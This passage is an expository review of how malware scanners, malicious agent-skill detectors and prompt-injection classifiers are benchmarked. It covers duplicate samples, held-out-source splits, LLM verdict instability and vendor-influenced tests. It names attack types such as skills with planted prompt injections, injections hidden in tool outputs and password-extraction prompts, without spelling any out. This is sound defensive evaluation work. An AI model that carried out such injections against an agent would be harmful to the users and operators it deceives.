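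In a retrospective test, the tester stops a product from updating and then uses it to scan malware that appeared afterwards. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) used 20 products frozen on 10 February 2010 to scan 27,271 malicious files that appeared between 11 and 18 February. The products detected between 11% and 63% of the files.

AV-Comparatives counted false alarms here too. TrustPort and Panda both detected 63%, but Panda received a lower award because it had raised 47 false alarms, compared with TrustPort's nine.

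It was difficult to decide which malware was new. AV-Comparatives consulted data from several vendors and found that some had seen certain files months or even years before others did. A file can therefore be new to one product and old to another in the same test.

Retrospective tests also understate what users get, because real products keep updating. AV-Comparatives told readers not to be alarmed by low percentages for this reason. Virus Bulletin tried to measure both situations. According to version 1.0 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, its Reactive/Proactive (RAP) test first gave each product full internet access and scanned malware from the previous ten days. It then cut the product off and scanned malware from the next ten days. The final score gave the connected result twice the weight:

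RAP average = (2 × reactive average + proactive average) / 3

Version 1.1 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 methodology* replaced the RAP test, whose relevance had gradually decreased. Freezing a product also cut it off from its vendor's cloud service, so the test probably became less realistic as products relied more on the cloud. AV-Comparatives' list of *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* shows retrospective tests up to 2015.

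Laboratories now mostly deal with the problem of old samples by collecting new ones continuously and letting products update. AVLab gathers new malware every day from honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attacks. Version 1.0 of the VB100 method used a continuous feed, managed by AMTSO, that supplied 1,200 to 1,300 new samples on an average day. Such tests measure how well an up-to-date product handles recent malware, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

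Tests of malware classifiers have a similar problem, since a random split can put newer malware in the training data and older malware in the test. TESSERACT, a 2019 study of Android malware by Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues, argued that all the training data should be older than all the test data, that the harmless and malicious apps should come from the same period, and that the test should contain a realistic share of malware.

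Outdated samples are less of a problem for skills so far, because the format dates only from October 2025. But a skill benchmark can become a known list, as the WildList did, and much faster if its contents are public.

### Repeated samples

Attackers can make a new malware file by changing a few bytes of an old one, so a large collection may contain many near-copies of the same malware. AV-Comparatives receives up to 300,000 new samples a day. When it builds the set for its Malware Protection Test, it groups variants together so that no single piece of malware is over-represented.

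Duplicate samples distort a test of any scanner. Suppose 50 of 100 malicious samples are copies of one skill and the other 50 are all different. A scanner that recognises only the copied skill has a detection rate of 50%, although it detects just one of 51 different attacks. The duplicates also make the effective sample size much smaller than 100, so the usual margin of error is too narrow.

A classifier that researchers train themselves can also score well by memorizing skills that have copies in both the training data and the test set.

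Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, measured how much repetition there is in published collections of malicious skills. (Their benchmark is separate from Guo and colleagues' *MalSkillBench*, which is one of the collections it combines.) They gathered 13 public sources, 11 of which supplied usable malicious skills, and reduced them in stages:

| Stage | Malicious skills |
|---|---|
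| Records in the original sources | 8,414 |
| After removing exact copies | 7,562 |
| After also ignoring differences in line endings, trailing spaces and blank lines | 7,539 |
| Families with a similar structure | 4,588 |

The largest group of exact copies had 54 members. Removing duplicates cut *MalSkillBench* alone from 3,944 malicious skills to 3,430, a reduction of about 13%. Guo and colleagues counted these duplicates as separate attacks in their published detection rates.

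Some skills also appear in more than one source. Almost three-quarters of the records from a source called Agent Skill Malware were also in *MalSkillBench*, so doing well on both is closer to passing one test than two.

To find looser resemblances, Wang and colleagues replaced details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders, then calculated a similarity score for pairs of skills:

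similarity = 0.36 × shared three-word sequences + 0.28 × similarity of weighted word counts + 0.14 × shared structural lines + 0.12 × shared words for behaviour + 0.10 × overlap of one text with the other

They linked skills that scored at least 0.68 and called each group a family. In one family, two skills for summarising YouTube transcripts had the same sections in the same order, except that one had an extra block of prerequisites. Most families have only one member, and the largest has 146.

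The families are approximate. A skill can join a family through a chain of intermediate skills without closely resembling every other member. An LLM reviewed 72 pairs of skills, each pair from the same family, and judged that every pair shared a template, but nobody checked how many related skills the method had failed to link.

Removing copies doesn't make the remaining samples independent. All 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious remained after deduplication, but one publisher was responsible for 85 of them. A scanner that recognised this publisher's habits could detect more than half of the set.

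### Identical skills with opposite labels

Wang and colleagues found 34 skill texts that were labelled malicious in one place and harmless in another. For example, AgentTrap, one of the sources, contains four identical copies of a spreadsheet skill, two labelled malicious and two harmless. The labels may have described the test environment around each copy, which is not part of the skill's text.

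A scanner that reads only the text must give all four copies the same verdict, and either verdict will be wrong for two of them. Wang and colleagues removed all 34 texts instead of choosing a label for each.

Of the 48,217 records that the sources presented as harmless, the benchmark includes only skills with reasonably strong evidence for the label. This ruled out ClawHub's automated verdicts and the 4,000 popular skills in *MalSkillBench*. The final benchmark has 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 harmless ones.

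### Three ways to divide the same benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained three simple text classifiers on part of the benchmark and tested them on the rest. The best one counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those rare across the collection, and learns how strongly each one predicts a malicious or harmless label. It reads only SKILL.md and doesn't use an LLM.

They split the skills in three main ways. The random split used 70% of skills for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Exact copies had already been removed, but 540 families still had members in more than one part. The family-separated split kept each malicious family in a single part. The held-out-source split used three whole sources only for testing.

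| Split | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,448 of 1,501 (96.5%) | 42 of 447 (9.4%) | 0.932 |
| Family-separated | 1,420 of 1,501 (94.6%) | 39 of 447 (8.7%) | 0.916 |
| Held-out source | 802 of 839 (95.6%) | 340 of 545 (62.4%) | 0.665 |

Separating the families made little difference, which suggests that shared templates were not the main reason for the high score on the random split. Wang and colleagues had removed the exact copies before making any of the splits, so this result doesn't show that duplication is harmless.

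With whole sources held out, the classifier detected malicious skills from new sources about as well as before, but its false alarms rose sharply. It flagged more than six in ten harmless skills from those sources.

### Why unfamiliar harmless skills looked malicious

One harmless skill, for building a Wix website feature, appeared with identical text in the test sets of both the random split and the held-out-source split. The classifier flags a skill if its score is above zero. It gave this skill −0.36 after training on the random split, but +0.51 when the skill's whole source was held out of training.

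The classifier seems to have learned what harmless skills looked like in its training data and treated other styles as malicious. The Wix skill came from the ATR Skill Security Benchmark, which supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills in the held-out test. The classifier flagged 64% of those 455, compared with 11% in the random split, where it had trained on other ATR skills.

The model had little chance to learn from its training data what harmless skills have in common. With the three sources held out, about 97% of the remaining harmless skills came from a single collection, SkillTrustBench. Malicious skills outnumbered harmless ones by about four to one. They were also much more varied, so a skill in an unfamiliar style was more likely to resemble a malicious one.

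A high detection rate on new sources is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a classifier can recognize attacks. A classifier that flags most unfamiliar skills will catch most unfamiliar attacks, even if it has learned nothing about attacks. Some malicious skills also keep their harmful code in separate scripts, which this classifier never saw. When it flagged one of those skills, it may have been reacting to the style of the instructions.

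Wang and colleagues tried two ways of reducing false alarms on held-out sources. Training and testing on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills cut the false alarm rate from 62.4% to 43.3%. When they instead removed phrases that the benchmarks' attack generators had left behind, such as markers around the original skill, the rate stayed at 62.4%. This suggests that the unequal numbers of malicious and harmless skills explain some of the false alarms, but few or none come from those phrases.

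### What the held-out-source test cannot isolate

Wang and colleagues warn against treating the drop from 0.932 to 0.665 as the effect of an unfamiliar source, because sources differ in many ways at once, such as their writing style, how they construct attacks, their labelling policy and their mix of malicious and harmless skills.

The three held-out sources were particularly uneven. SkillHarm supplied 728 malicious skills and no harmless ones, while ATR supplied 21 malicious and 455 harmless, so the test measured detection mostly on one source and false alarms mostly on another. Even with these sources held out, 321 families still had members on more than one side of the split.

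The kinds of attack also differ between sources. Of the 3,320 malicious skills that Wang and colleagues could identify as running or delivering code, 2,755 came from SkillTrustBench. Holding out SkillTrustBench removes most examples of this kind of attack from training, along with everything else peculiar to that source.

Results also depend heavily on which source the tester holds out. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the best classifier, leaving out one source at a time:

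| Held-out source | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SkillFortifyBench | 100% | 50.0% |
| ATR Skill Security | 95.2% | 63.3% |
| SkillTrustBench | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| AgentTrap | 67.4% | 93.3% |

On AgentTrap, the classifier flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. Its detection rate was therefore not always high on new sources, but its false alarm rate was at least 50% every time. The over-flagging is a more dependable finding than any single score.

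Most of the benchmark's attacks are artificial, so even a perfect result on held-out sources would not show how well the classifier would work in a registry. Wang and colleagues could confirm that 413 of the original 8,414 malicious records came from real use. Adding the 703 real skills in *MalSkillBench* brings the share to about 13%. Most of the rest are attacks that researchers constructed or inserted into existing skills, and real attackers may use different methods.

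### Existing scanners on the same skills

Wang and colleagues also ran existing scanners on the held-out sources. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector caught none and flagged 0.6%. (A third scanner, SkillFortify, caught 25.3% but flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills.)

These scanners failed in the opposite way from the text classifier, but probably not mainly because the sources were unfamiliar. Nobody trained them on the rest of the benchmark, and they did almost as badly on all 9,740 skills, where Cisco's scanner caught 6.4% and SkillSpector caught 3.3%.

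The set-up explains at least some of this. Wang and colleagues ran both scanners locally without an LLM and gave them only each skill's SKILL.md, so Cisco's checks for dangerous Python code had no separate scripts to inspect. The results are weak evidence of how either product would perform with all its features switched on and a complete skill to scan.

A scanner that never trained on a benchmark can still score very differently on different sources because some attacks are harder to recognise. Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning it, yet its detection rate fell sharply on skills from other sources. Such a drop doesn't necessarily mean that a scanner has memorised anything.

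### Prompt classifiers on unseen datasets

Researchers often test prompt classifiers on a combination of public datasets, some entirely malicious and others entirely harmless. A classifier can then get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, it might learn that anything formatted like a company email is harmless.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates results. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input an LLM's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Fomin first tested them on prompts from the datasets they were trained on, then retrained them with one whole dataset left out each time and tested them on that dataset.

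The study's main measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test dataset was new. The classifier scored the harmless prompt higher in about one pair in 11, up from about one in 250. The drop was similar for Google's Gemma 3 27B and roughly twice as large for two small Qwen models.

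The combined figure pools scores from a different classifier for each held-out dataset, and those scores may not be on quite the same scale. Accuracy on individual datasets is easier to interpret:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
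| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences may not mean much. The large differences are meaningful, and they include both false alarms and missed attacks. On ordinary emails from Enron, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On Mosscap, where people try to get a model to reveal a password, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. Unlike the skill classifier, these classifiers also missed many more attacks when a source was new.

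Testers can't use a classifier's score on familiar datasets to predict how much worse it will do on unfamiliar ones. All four models had an AUC above 0.99 on familiar datasets. But when Fomin trained the classifiers without InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the one built on Llama detected 98.9% of those attacks and the one built on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

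Fomin trained a separate classifier that identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the prompts did contain the information needed for this shortcut. It is less clear whether the shortcut caused the drop. Disabling 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop. Seven standard methods for making classifiers work better on new data did not eliminate the drop either.

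Testing a classifier on a dataset left out of training can also overstate how well it performs. If that dataset was made in the same way as one used in training, the classifier has in effect already seen it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that partly guards against this by first removing duplicates across datasets. The evaluation also sets the threshold at a low false alarm rate, then checks whether that threshold still works on the left-out dataset. This check is useful because an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing what the next prompts will look like.

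### Fixed public sets and fresh private ones

The best argument for a fixed public test set is that people can compare results. If two teams test their scanners on different skills, nobody can tell whether the better score comes from a better scanner or easier skills. In Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007), Mary Landesman argued that the WildList had improved detection across the industry by setting "a standard, definable bar". Vendors had to share samples to meet that bar.

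Public samples are also easier to check. Wang and colleagues could find repeats and contradictory labels in other researchers' collections only because they could obtain the skills. A private set might contain the same mistakes for years without anyone outside the lab noticing.

Publishing a test set lets vendors tune their products to it. Wang and colleagues released the exact text of 9,735 of their 9,740 skills, which helps others reproduce their results. But future LLMs may be trained on those skills, possibly with their labels, and a scanner built on such an LLM could recognise the benchmark even if its vendor didn't intend it to.

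Testers can have reason to keep even harmless samples secret. Hawes reported in 2009 that Virus Bulletin had removed several clean files from its collection because products had flagged them in earlier tests, which revealed that they were in the set. The worry was that an unscrupulous vendor might pass such files to rivals as malware, so that the rivals' products would raise false alarms in the next test.

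Testers have less time to confirm that fresh samples are malicious. Virus Bulletin checked its samples by scanning them with several antivirus engines and examining the doubtful ones by hand. For very new malware, this method could favour attacks that some engines already detect. Virus Bulletin didn't let vendors dispute the several thousand samples in its RAP test. The Diversity Test that replaced it used only 750 to 1,000 samples so that vendors could dispute them.

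Comparing scanners fairly within a single test doesn't require a permanent set of samples. A laboratory can collect new samples and run every product on them at the same time, as AV-Comparatives does. But this method doesn't allow researchers to compare results from different months or run a new scanner on an old test. Researchers who publish months apart need to make such comparisons, and for them a fixed benchmark with published splits is hard to replace.

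A fixed set also stops being useful for comparison once most products do well on it. The five products in the table from April 2009 all scored 100% on the WildList, and their scores differed only on the newer trojans. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* (version 1.2) warns that the test is not suitable for comparing products or judging their full protection. Virus Bulletin (2025) still uses the VB100 to certify that products can detect common Windows malware without too many false alarms. For skill scanners, a good score on a public benchmark is likewise better evidence of basic competence than of protection against future attacks.

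## The version, settings and model that a test covers

Three research teams have tested Cisco's Skill Scanner with its LLM switched off. It caught 6% of the malicious skills with a 1% false alarm rate in Wang and colleagues' test, 36% with a 12% rate in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), and 91% with a 55% rate in Truong-Le and colleagues' test.

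Different samples explain part of this spread, but the teams also set up the scanner differently. Truong-Le and colleagues counted an alert of any severity as a flag, while the other two teams required a finding rated high or critical. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's SKILL.md, while the others mostly gave it the bundled files too.

A score therefore belongs to one configuration: a version of the scanner and its rules, an alert threshold, an LLM (if any) with its prompt and sampling settings, and the files the tester supplied. Changing any of these can change the score:

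- **Rules.** An earlier version of NVIDIA's project page for SkillSpector lists 64 vulnerability patterns in 16 categories, compared with 68 in 17 in its documentation.
- **Threshold.** In Wang and colleagues' test, SkillSpector caught 3.3% of malicious skills if only "do not install" counted as a flag, and 15.1% if "caution" counted too. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 4.2%.
- **Files.** Part of the job of skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, is to check where a skill came from. The datasets that Yang and colleagues used don't include this information, so they couldn't test that part properly.

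Some scanners don't provide a threshold. When Yang and colleagues tested Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, it returned a safety score out of 100 but no verdict, so they counted a score of 60 or below as a flag. A flag therefore required one high-severity finding or two medium ones.

### Comparisons with the LLM switched off

Several public comparisons tested LLM-capable scanners without the LLM. Wang and colleagues tested SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner this way. Rami McCarthy ran eight scanners offline for ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, using only static analysis, though some also had an LLM mode.

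McCarthy tested the scanners on three known malicious skills, all from one attack campaign. A scanner called agentvet detected all three, and Cisco's missed all three. McCarthy thought Cisco's scanner probably missed them because it needed its LLM. But even if the three skills were unrelated, a scanner that catches 63% of such skills would miss all three about 5% of the time. McCarthy also had AI agents examine each scanner's five most severely rated skills. The agents judged none of these 35 different skills to be malicious.

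The table compares these set-ups with tests that switched the LLM on. *SkillSecurer* is *SkillSecurer* (2026), a study of prompt injections planted in skills.

| Test | Tool | LLM | Model | What counted as a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector | Off | – | "Do not install" |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner | Off | – | Any high or critical finding |
| McCarthy | Eight scanners, including Cisco's | Off | – | Any detection, even a generic one |
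| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner | Off | – | Any alert |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner | On | Qwen3 8B | The scanner's own "unsafe" verdict |
| Yang and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner | Off and on | Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 | Any high or critical finding |
| Yang and colleagues | SkillSpector | Off and on | Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 | "Do not install" |
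| Yang and colleagues | AI-Infra-Guard | On | Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 | A score of 60 or below |
| *SkillSecurer* | Cisco Skill Scanner, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard | Off where possible, and on | Claude Sonnet 5 | A finding about the planted injection |

Even when a comparison turns on every scanner's LLM, the scanners may not all use the same model. *SKILLLITE* (2026) introduces a scanner built on a small model, Gemma4:e4b. The researchers planned to run rival scanners on that model too, but SkillSpector didn't run reliably with it, so they used GPT-4.1-nano for SkillSpector instead. This was more generous to SkillSpector than counting its crashes as missed detections, but the scanners' scores also reflect the different models.

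Cost is one reason to leave the LLM off. Yang and colleagues estimate that a SkillSpector scan costs about 0.3 cents per skill with Qwen3.6 and 16 cents with GPT-5.4. Scanning the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot once would cost roughly $210 with Qwen3.6 or $10,900 with GPT-5.4.

### What a test without the LLM can show

A test with the LLM off measures only the static rules, so a poor result is not evidence that LLMs are bad at finding malicious skills. The test is still useful to anyone who runs the scanner without the LLM, perhaps because they can't send private code to an outside model.

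In the version of Cisco's scanner that Yang and colleagues tested, the LLM can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove any. Switching it on therefore can't lower the detection rate or the false alarm rate for the same skills and threshold, so the rates measured with the LLM off are minimums for the full scanner. This may not be true of scanners that use their LLM differently.

This helps explain why Cisco's scanner caught fewer malicious skills with its LLM on in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. If the version they tested combined findings in the same way, the LLM can't have caused the drop, and the likely cause is the stricter flagging rule they used when the LLM was on. False alarms rose despite that rule, so the LLM probably added some false findings.

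SkillSpector, by contrast, runs a second LLM pass that reviews all the findings from the static rules and the first LLM checks, and discards any it can't confirm. This can remove correct detections as well as false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested it on 95 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, leaving out those whose label they disagreed with or found doubtful. SkillSpector caught 96% of the 95 with its LLM off, 48% with Qwen3.6, and 99% with GPT-5.4. Its detection rate with an LLM can therefore be higher or lower than its rate with static rules alone.

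### Different models inside the same scanner

Yang and colleagues tested each LLM-based scanner with three models on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Scanner | LLM off | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 36%, 12% | 95%, 18% | 94%, 18% | 88%, 17% |
| SkillSpector | 52%, 17% | 69%, 7% | 86%, 10% | 94%, 22% |
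| skill-vetter | – | 93%, 6% | 92%, 7% | 95%, 31% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 88%, 14% | 80%, 7% | 86%, 8% |

Both scanners that could run without an LLM had higher detection rates when they used one, whichever model it was. This is much better evidence for LLM-based scanning than the evidence against it from tests with the LLM off, though most of the malicious skills were artificial.

No model was best in every scanner. Among the LLMs tested, GPT-5.4 gave SkillSpector its highest detection rate but Cisco's scanner its lowest. In skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 raised about five times as many false alarms as Qwen3.6 while catching only slightly more malicious skills. A buyer therefore can't judge a scanner by its model alone.

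Some differences are much larger than the averages suggest. AI-Infra-Guard caught 73% of the 95 real malicious skills with Qwen3.6, 47% with GPT-5.4 and 9% with DeepSeek-V4. The settings differed as well as the model, since Yang and colleagues turned off Qwen3.6's step-by-step reasoning in this scanner to stop some scans taking over 1,000 seconds.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter about when to dismiss a suspected attack and when to treat sensitive behaviour as legitimate. They then tested it on skills they hadn't used to write the instructions. With GPT-5.4, average false alarms on 150 harmless *MalSkillBench* skills fell from 66 to 9, and missed attacks fell from 11 to 6 out of 150. But with Qwen3.6 on another benchmark, skill-vetter's F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.40 under the new prompt.

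### Verdicts that change between identical runs

LLMs usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable word. Even then, tiny rounding differences can change the output, for example when a server processes the same request alongside different requests from other users.

To measure this variation, Yang and colleagues ran the LLM-based scanners three times with Qwen3.6 on the same seven datasets. The table shows how many skills did not get the same verdict every time.

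| Scanner | Most stable dataset | Least stable dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 1% | 16% |
| skill-vetter | 3% | 33% |
| SkillSpector | 12% | 57% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 11% | 64% |

The overall scores were much steadier. In 23 of 28 combinations of scanner and dataset, the standard deviation of F1 was no more than 0.02. Scores can stay steady while individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a scanner catches 80 of 100 malicious skills, then on a second run misses ten of those and catches ten it had missed, its detection rate is 80% both times, but its verdicts on 20 skills have changed.

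Results also varied between runs in other measurements. Yang and colleagues report that, according to Cisco's own documentation, the verdict changed for 14% of skills across five runs at temperature zero. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an LLM that classified vulnerabilities in skills, also at temperature zero, changed its answer on 11 of 200 skills between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which studied an LLM that compares chatbots' answers, repeating the same evaluation moved the total score by only about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts.

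The variation seems to come mainly from the LLM's judgement. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of a software library for security bugs. The pattern-matching stage found the same candidates every time, and nearly all the variation came from differences in which candidates the LLM classified as real.

A steady average is reassuring for a tester comparing scanners, but less so for a publisher whose skill gets one scan. Repeated scans can also change a scanner's effective threshold. Suppose a harmless skill has a 10% chance of a flag on each scan, and a registry rescans it daily and blocks it after any flag. If the scans are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is:

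1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

The same policy would also catch more malicious skills. A test that scanned each skill once would understate both rates.

Taking a majority vote, as Cisco's scanner can do with its LLM findings, helps only a little with the closest cases. A malicious skill that a scanner flags 70% of the time would be flagged by a majority of three votes 78% of the time, and one that it flags half the time would still be flagged half the time.

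Run-to-run variation also makes it harder to measure the effect of a new setting. Rewording the prompt in *Agent Skills in the Wild* changed 18 of 200 classifications, but rerunning the same prompt had changed 11. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends comparing any change of set-up with a repeat run of the original set-up. Under AMTSO's draft, testers should repeat runs whose results vary and report the spread.

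### Hosted models that change without a new scanner version

Many scanners send skills to a model that another company hosts. If that company updates the model but keeps the name that the scanner uses to request it, the scanner's verdicts can change even though its code, version number and settings stay the same.

It is easy to miss which version of a model a test covers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested one of its judging models as "jev-latest" and didn't record which version answered in the main runs. A separate stability check on the same day recorded the version, and all 2,250 of its requests went to 1.13.0, so the main runs probably used it too. Anyone who requests "jev-latest" a few months later may get a different model.

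Nobody seems to have published a test of a skill scanner before and after its hosted model was updated. Yang and colleagues' results show that switching to another company's model can make a large difference, but updating the same model may have a smaller effect. *Agent Skills in the Wild* records the model version and the month of the test, and warns that replicating the study with other prompts or model versions could shift results for individual categories by up to 10%.

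A tester can avoid silent updates by downloading a model and running it locally, as Yang and colleagues did with Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. That makes the test easier to repeat, but its result may still go out of date for users whose scanner calls a hosted model.

### VirusTotal's warning about comparing products

Antivirus testers have faced similar problems with scanners that run differently in a test than on a customer's computer. In 2007, a news story claimed that VirusTotal had tested 33 security products and that only Finjan's had blocked an attack. In a post first published after that story, VirusTotal (2012) replied that it had run no such test and that its service "was not designed as a tool to perform AV comparative analyses".

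VirusTotal gave two main reasons: its command-line engines may lack some of the full products' defences, and it runs desktop products alongside network gateway products, which may flag files more aggressively because their false alarms are less visible. In its current documentation, VirusTotal adds that vendors very often configure their engines specially for its service, for instance with stronger detection rules, different use of the cloud or beta signatures. An engine can therefore do better or worse on VirusTotal than in the product a customer buys.

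People kept making such comparisons anyway. In *Only X Out of 32 Antivirus Products Detect This!* (2008), Stevens complained about researchers who uploaded a file to VirusTotal and wrote as if they had tested 32 products. Virus Bulletin wrote in *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) that quoting low VirusTotal detection rates was still fairly common.

### Cloud look-ups and default settings

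Some skill scanners depend on outside data, like antivirus products that rely on a vendor's cloud service. SkillSpector checks a skill's software dependencies against an online database of known vulnerabilities, and uses a small built-in list if it can't connect. An offline test of such a scanner leaves out this data as well as the LLM.

A vendor whose product does badly can complain, sometimes fairly, that the tester misconfigured it. Wang and colleagues disclose that they ran Cisco's scanner with version 1.4.0 of a pattern-matching library, although the scanner requires at least 1.10. They therefore limit their conclusions to that set-up.

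The usual argument for testing with default settings is that most users never change them, and a vendor who thinks other settings would protect people better can make those the default. AMTSO's whole-product guidelines also generally favour defaults, which seems right for a consumer antivirus product that works as soon as someone installs it.

The default is harder to identify for a scanner that needs an LLM. According to NVIDIA's documentation, SkillSpector runs static checks by default and can add LLM analysis. But the project page describes a switch for skipping the LLM, which suggests that the LLM is on by default. Even then, the user has to supply access to a model.

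The default model also depends on where the user gets that access, so two users who both keep the defaults could get quite different protection. The project page lists GPT-5.4 for OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for NVIDIA's own service. In Yang and colleagues' test, SkillSpector caught 94% of malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but raised more than twice as many false alarms with GPT-5.4.

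## Tests run or paid for by vendors

The people who choose a test's samples, settings and threshold often work for a company that sells one of the scanners. Their results may still be accurate, but readers need to know which choices the vendor controlled and whether other reasonable choices would have changed the score.

### Who chooses the samples, the settings and what to publish

A vendor can test its own product, test its rivals' products, or pay a laboratory to run a test. A laboratory can also test a product without the vendor's consent.

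| Arrangement | Samples | Settings and threshold | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor tests its own product | The vendor chooses, and may have written the detection rules with the same attacks in mind | The vendor can tune them to the samples | The vendor can drop a poor result |
| A vendor tests rivals | The vendor can pick attacks that it knows rivals miss | The vendor may not know how to set up the rivals' products, or may not try very hard | The vendor decides after seeing who won |
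| A vendor pays a laboratory | The laboratory usually chooses, sometimes with the vendor's advice | The vendor can help to set up its own product, but its rivals may get no such chance | The contract may let the vendor decide |
| A laboratory tests without consent | The laboratory chooses | The laboratory may get them wrong | The laboratory decides, though the vendor may go to court |

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every test is fair. Suppose a scanner catches 80% of malicious skills, and its vendor pays for five tests with 100 malicious samples each. The results will vary by a few points by chance, and the best of the five will be about 85% on average. If the vendor publishes only the best result, it will overstate the scanner's detection rate by about five points on average.

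Academic researchers can have a stake in the result too. Truong-Le and colleagues tested a detector they had built, as did Huang and colleagues, and both detectors performed well.

### Samples and builds from antivirus vendors

In April 2017, the technology news site Ars Technica reported that an engineer had compared antivirus products using 48 files supplied by Cylance, one of the vendors. Cylance's product flagged all 48, while rival products flagged most of them. The engineer then examined the files more closely and concluded that seven were not malware. The test had therefore credited Cylance's product for seven false alarms and penalized any rival that correctly passed those files.

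This is one unnamed engineer's account, so it is weak evidence of how Cylance usually behaved. But it shows that customers can run a test themselves and still depend on the vendor's choices. Checking the samples revealed the problem, which a buyer who only compared the scores would have missed.

A vendor can also influence a test through the product it submits. In April 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly withdrew all the certifications and rankings they had given the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 that year. Qihoo had submitted versions with a detection engine from another vendor, Bitdefender, switched on and one of its own engines switched off. The versions it distributed in its main markets had the opposite settings. The laboratories said their test data suggested that users were getting considerably less protection and more false alarms than the scores implied.

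A laboratory that downloaded the product itself might still have missed this, because Qihoo had also posted the better-scoring versions on parts of its website that appeared to be public. The laboratory had to compare its copy with the one that ordinary users received.

That comparison could be harder for an LLM-based scanner that runs on the vendor's servers, because the tester would have no file to compare. The vendor controls which model answers each request, and could in principle give a tester's account a stronger model than its customers get. As a precaution, the tester could buy an ordinary account under another name and check that both accounts give similar verdicts.

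### NSS Labs and testing without consent

If vendors' involvement causes problems, laboratories could buy products and test them whether or not the vendors agree. The American laboratory NSS Labs did this and ended up in two legal disputes.

In 2017, the security company CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test that included its Falcon product. The judge refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released the results. When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs retracted its results for Falcon and acknowledged that the test was incomplete and that Falcon's prevention features had not been properly switched on. This statement was part of a settlement, so it may reflect negotiation as well as the evidence. But it supports a common complaint by vendors that a laboratory working without their help can test a product in a state that no sensible customer would use.

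The other dispute was about whether vendors could stop such tests. In September 2018, NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had used AMTSO to organise a boycott of laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's Standard, and that vendors' licence terms kept testers from examining the products. AMTSO denied the allegations. NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike and later dropped its claims against the others, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott.

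Requiring the vendor's consent would let vendors with weak products avoid tests, while testing without contacting the vendor makes setup mistakes more likely. A reasonable compromise is to give vendors notice and a chance to correct mistakes, but not a veto.

### What AMTSO's Standard requires

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) mostly follows this compromise. The details below come from version 1.2, which AMTSO's board approved in June 2019. A laboratory's test plan from March 2026 refers to version 1.3, so some of these details may have changed.

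A laboratory must notify vendors between two months and five business days before the test begins. (AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days.) Posting a notice on AMTSO's website is enough, even if the vendor never sees it. A vendor can then choose to become a "participant" and deal with the laboratory directly. If it declines, the laboratory can still test its product.

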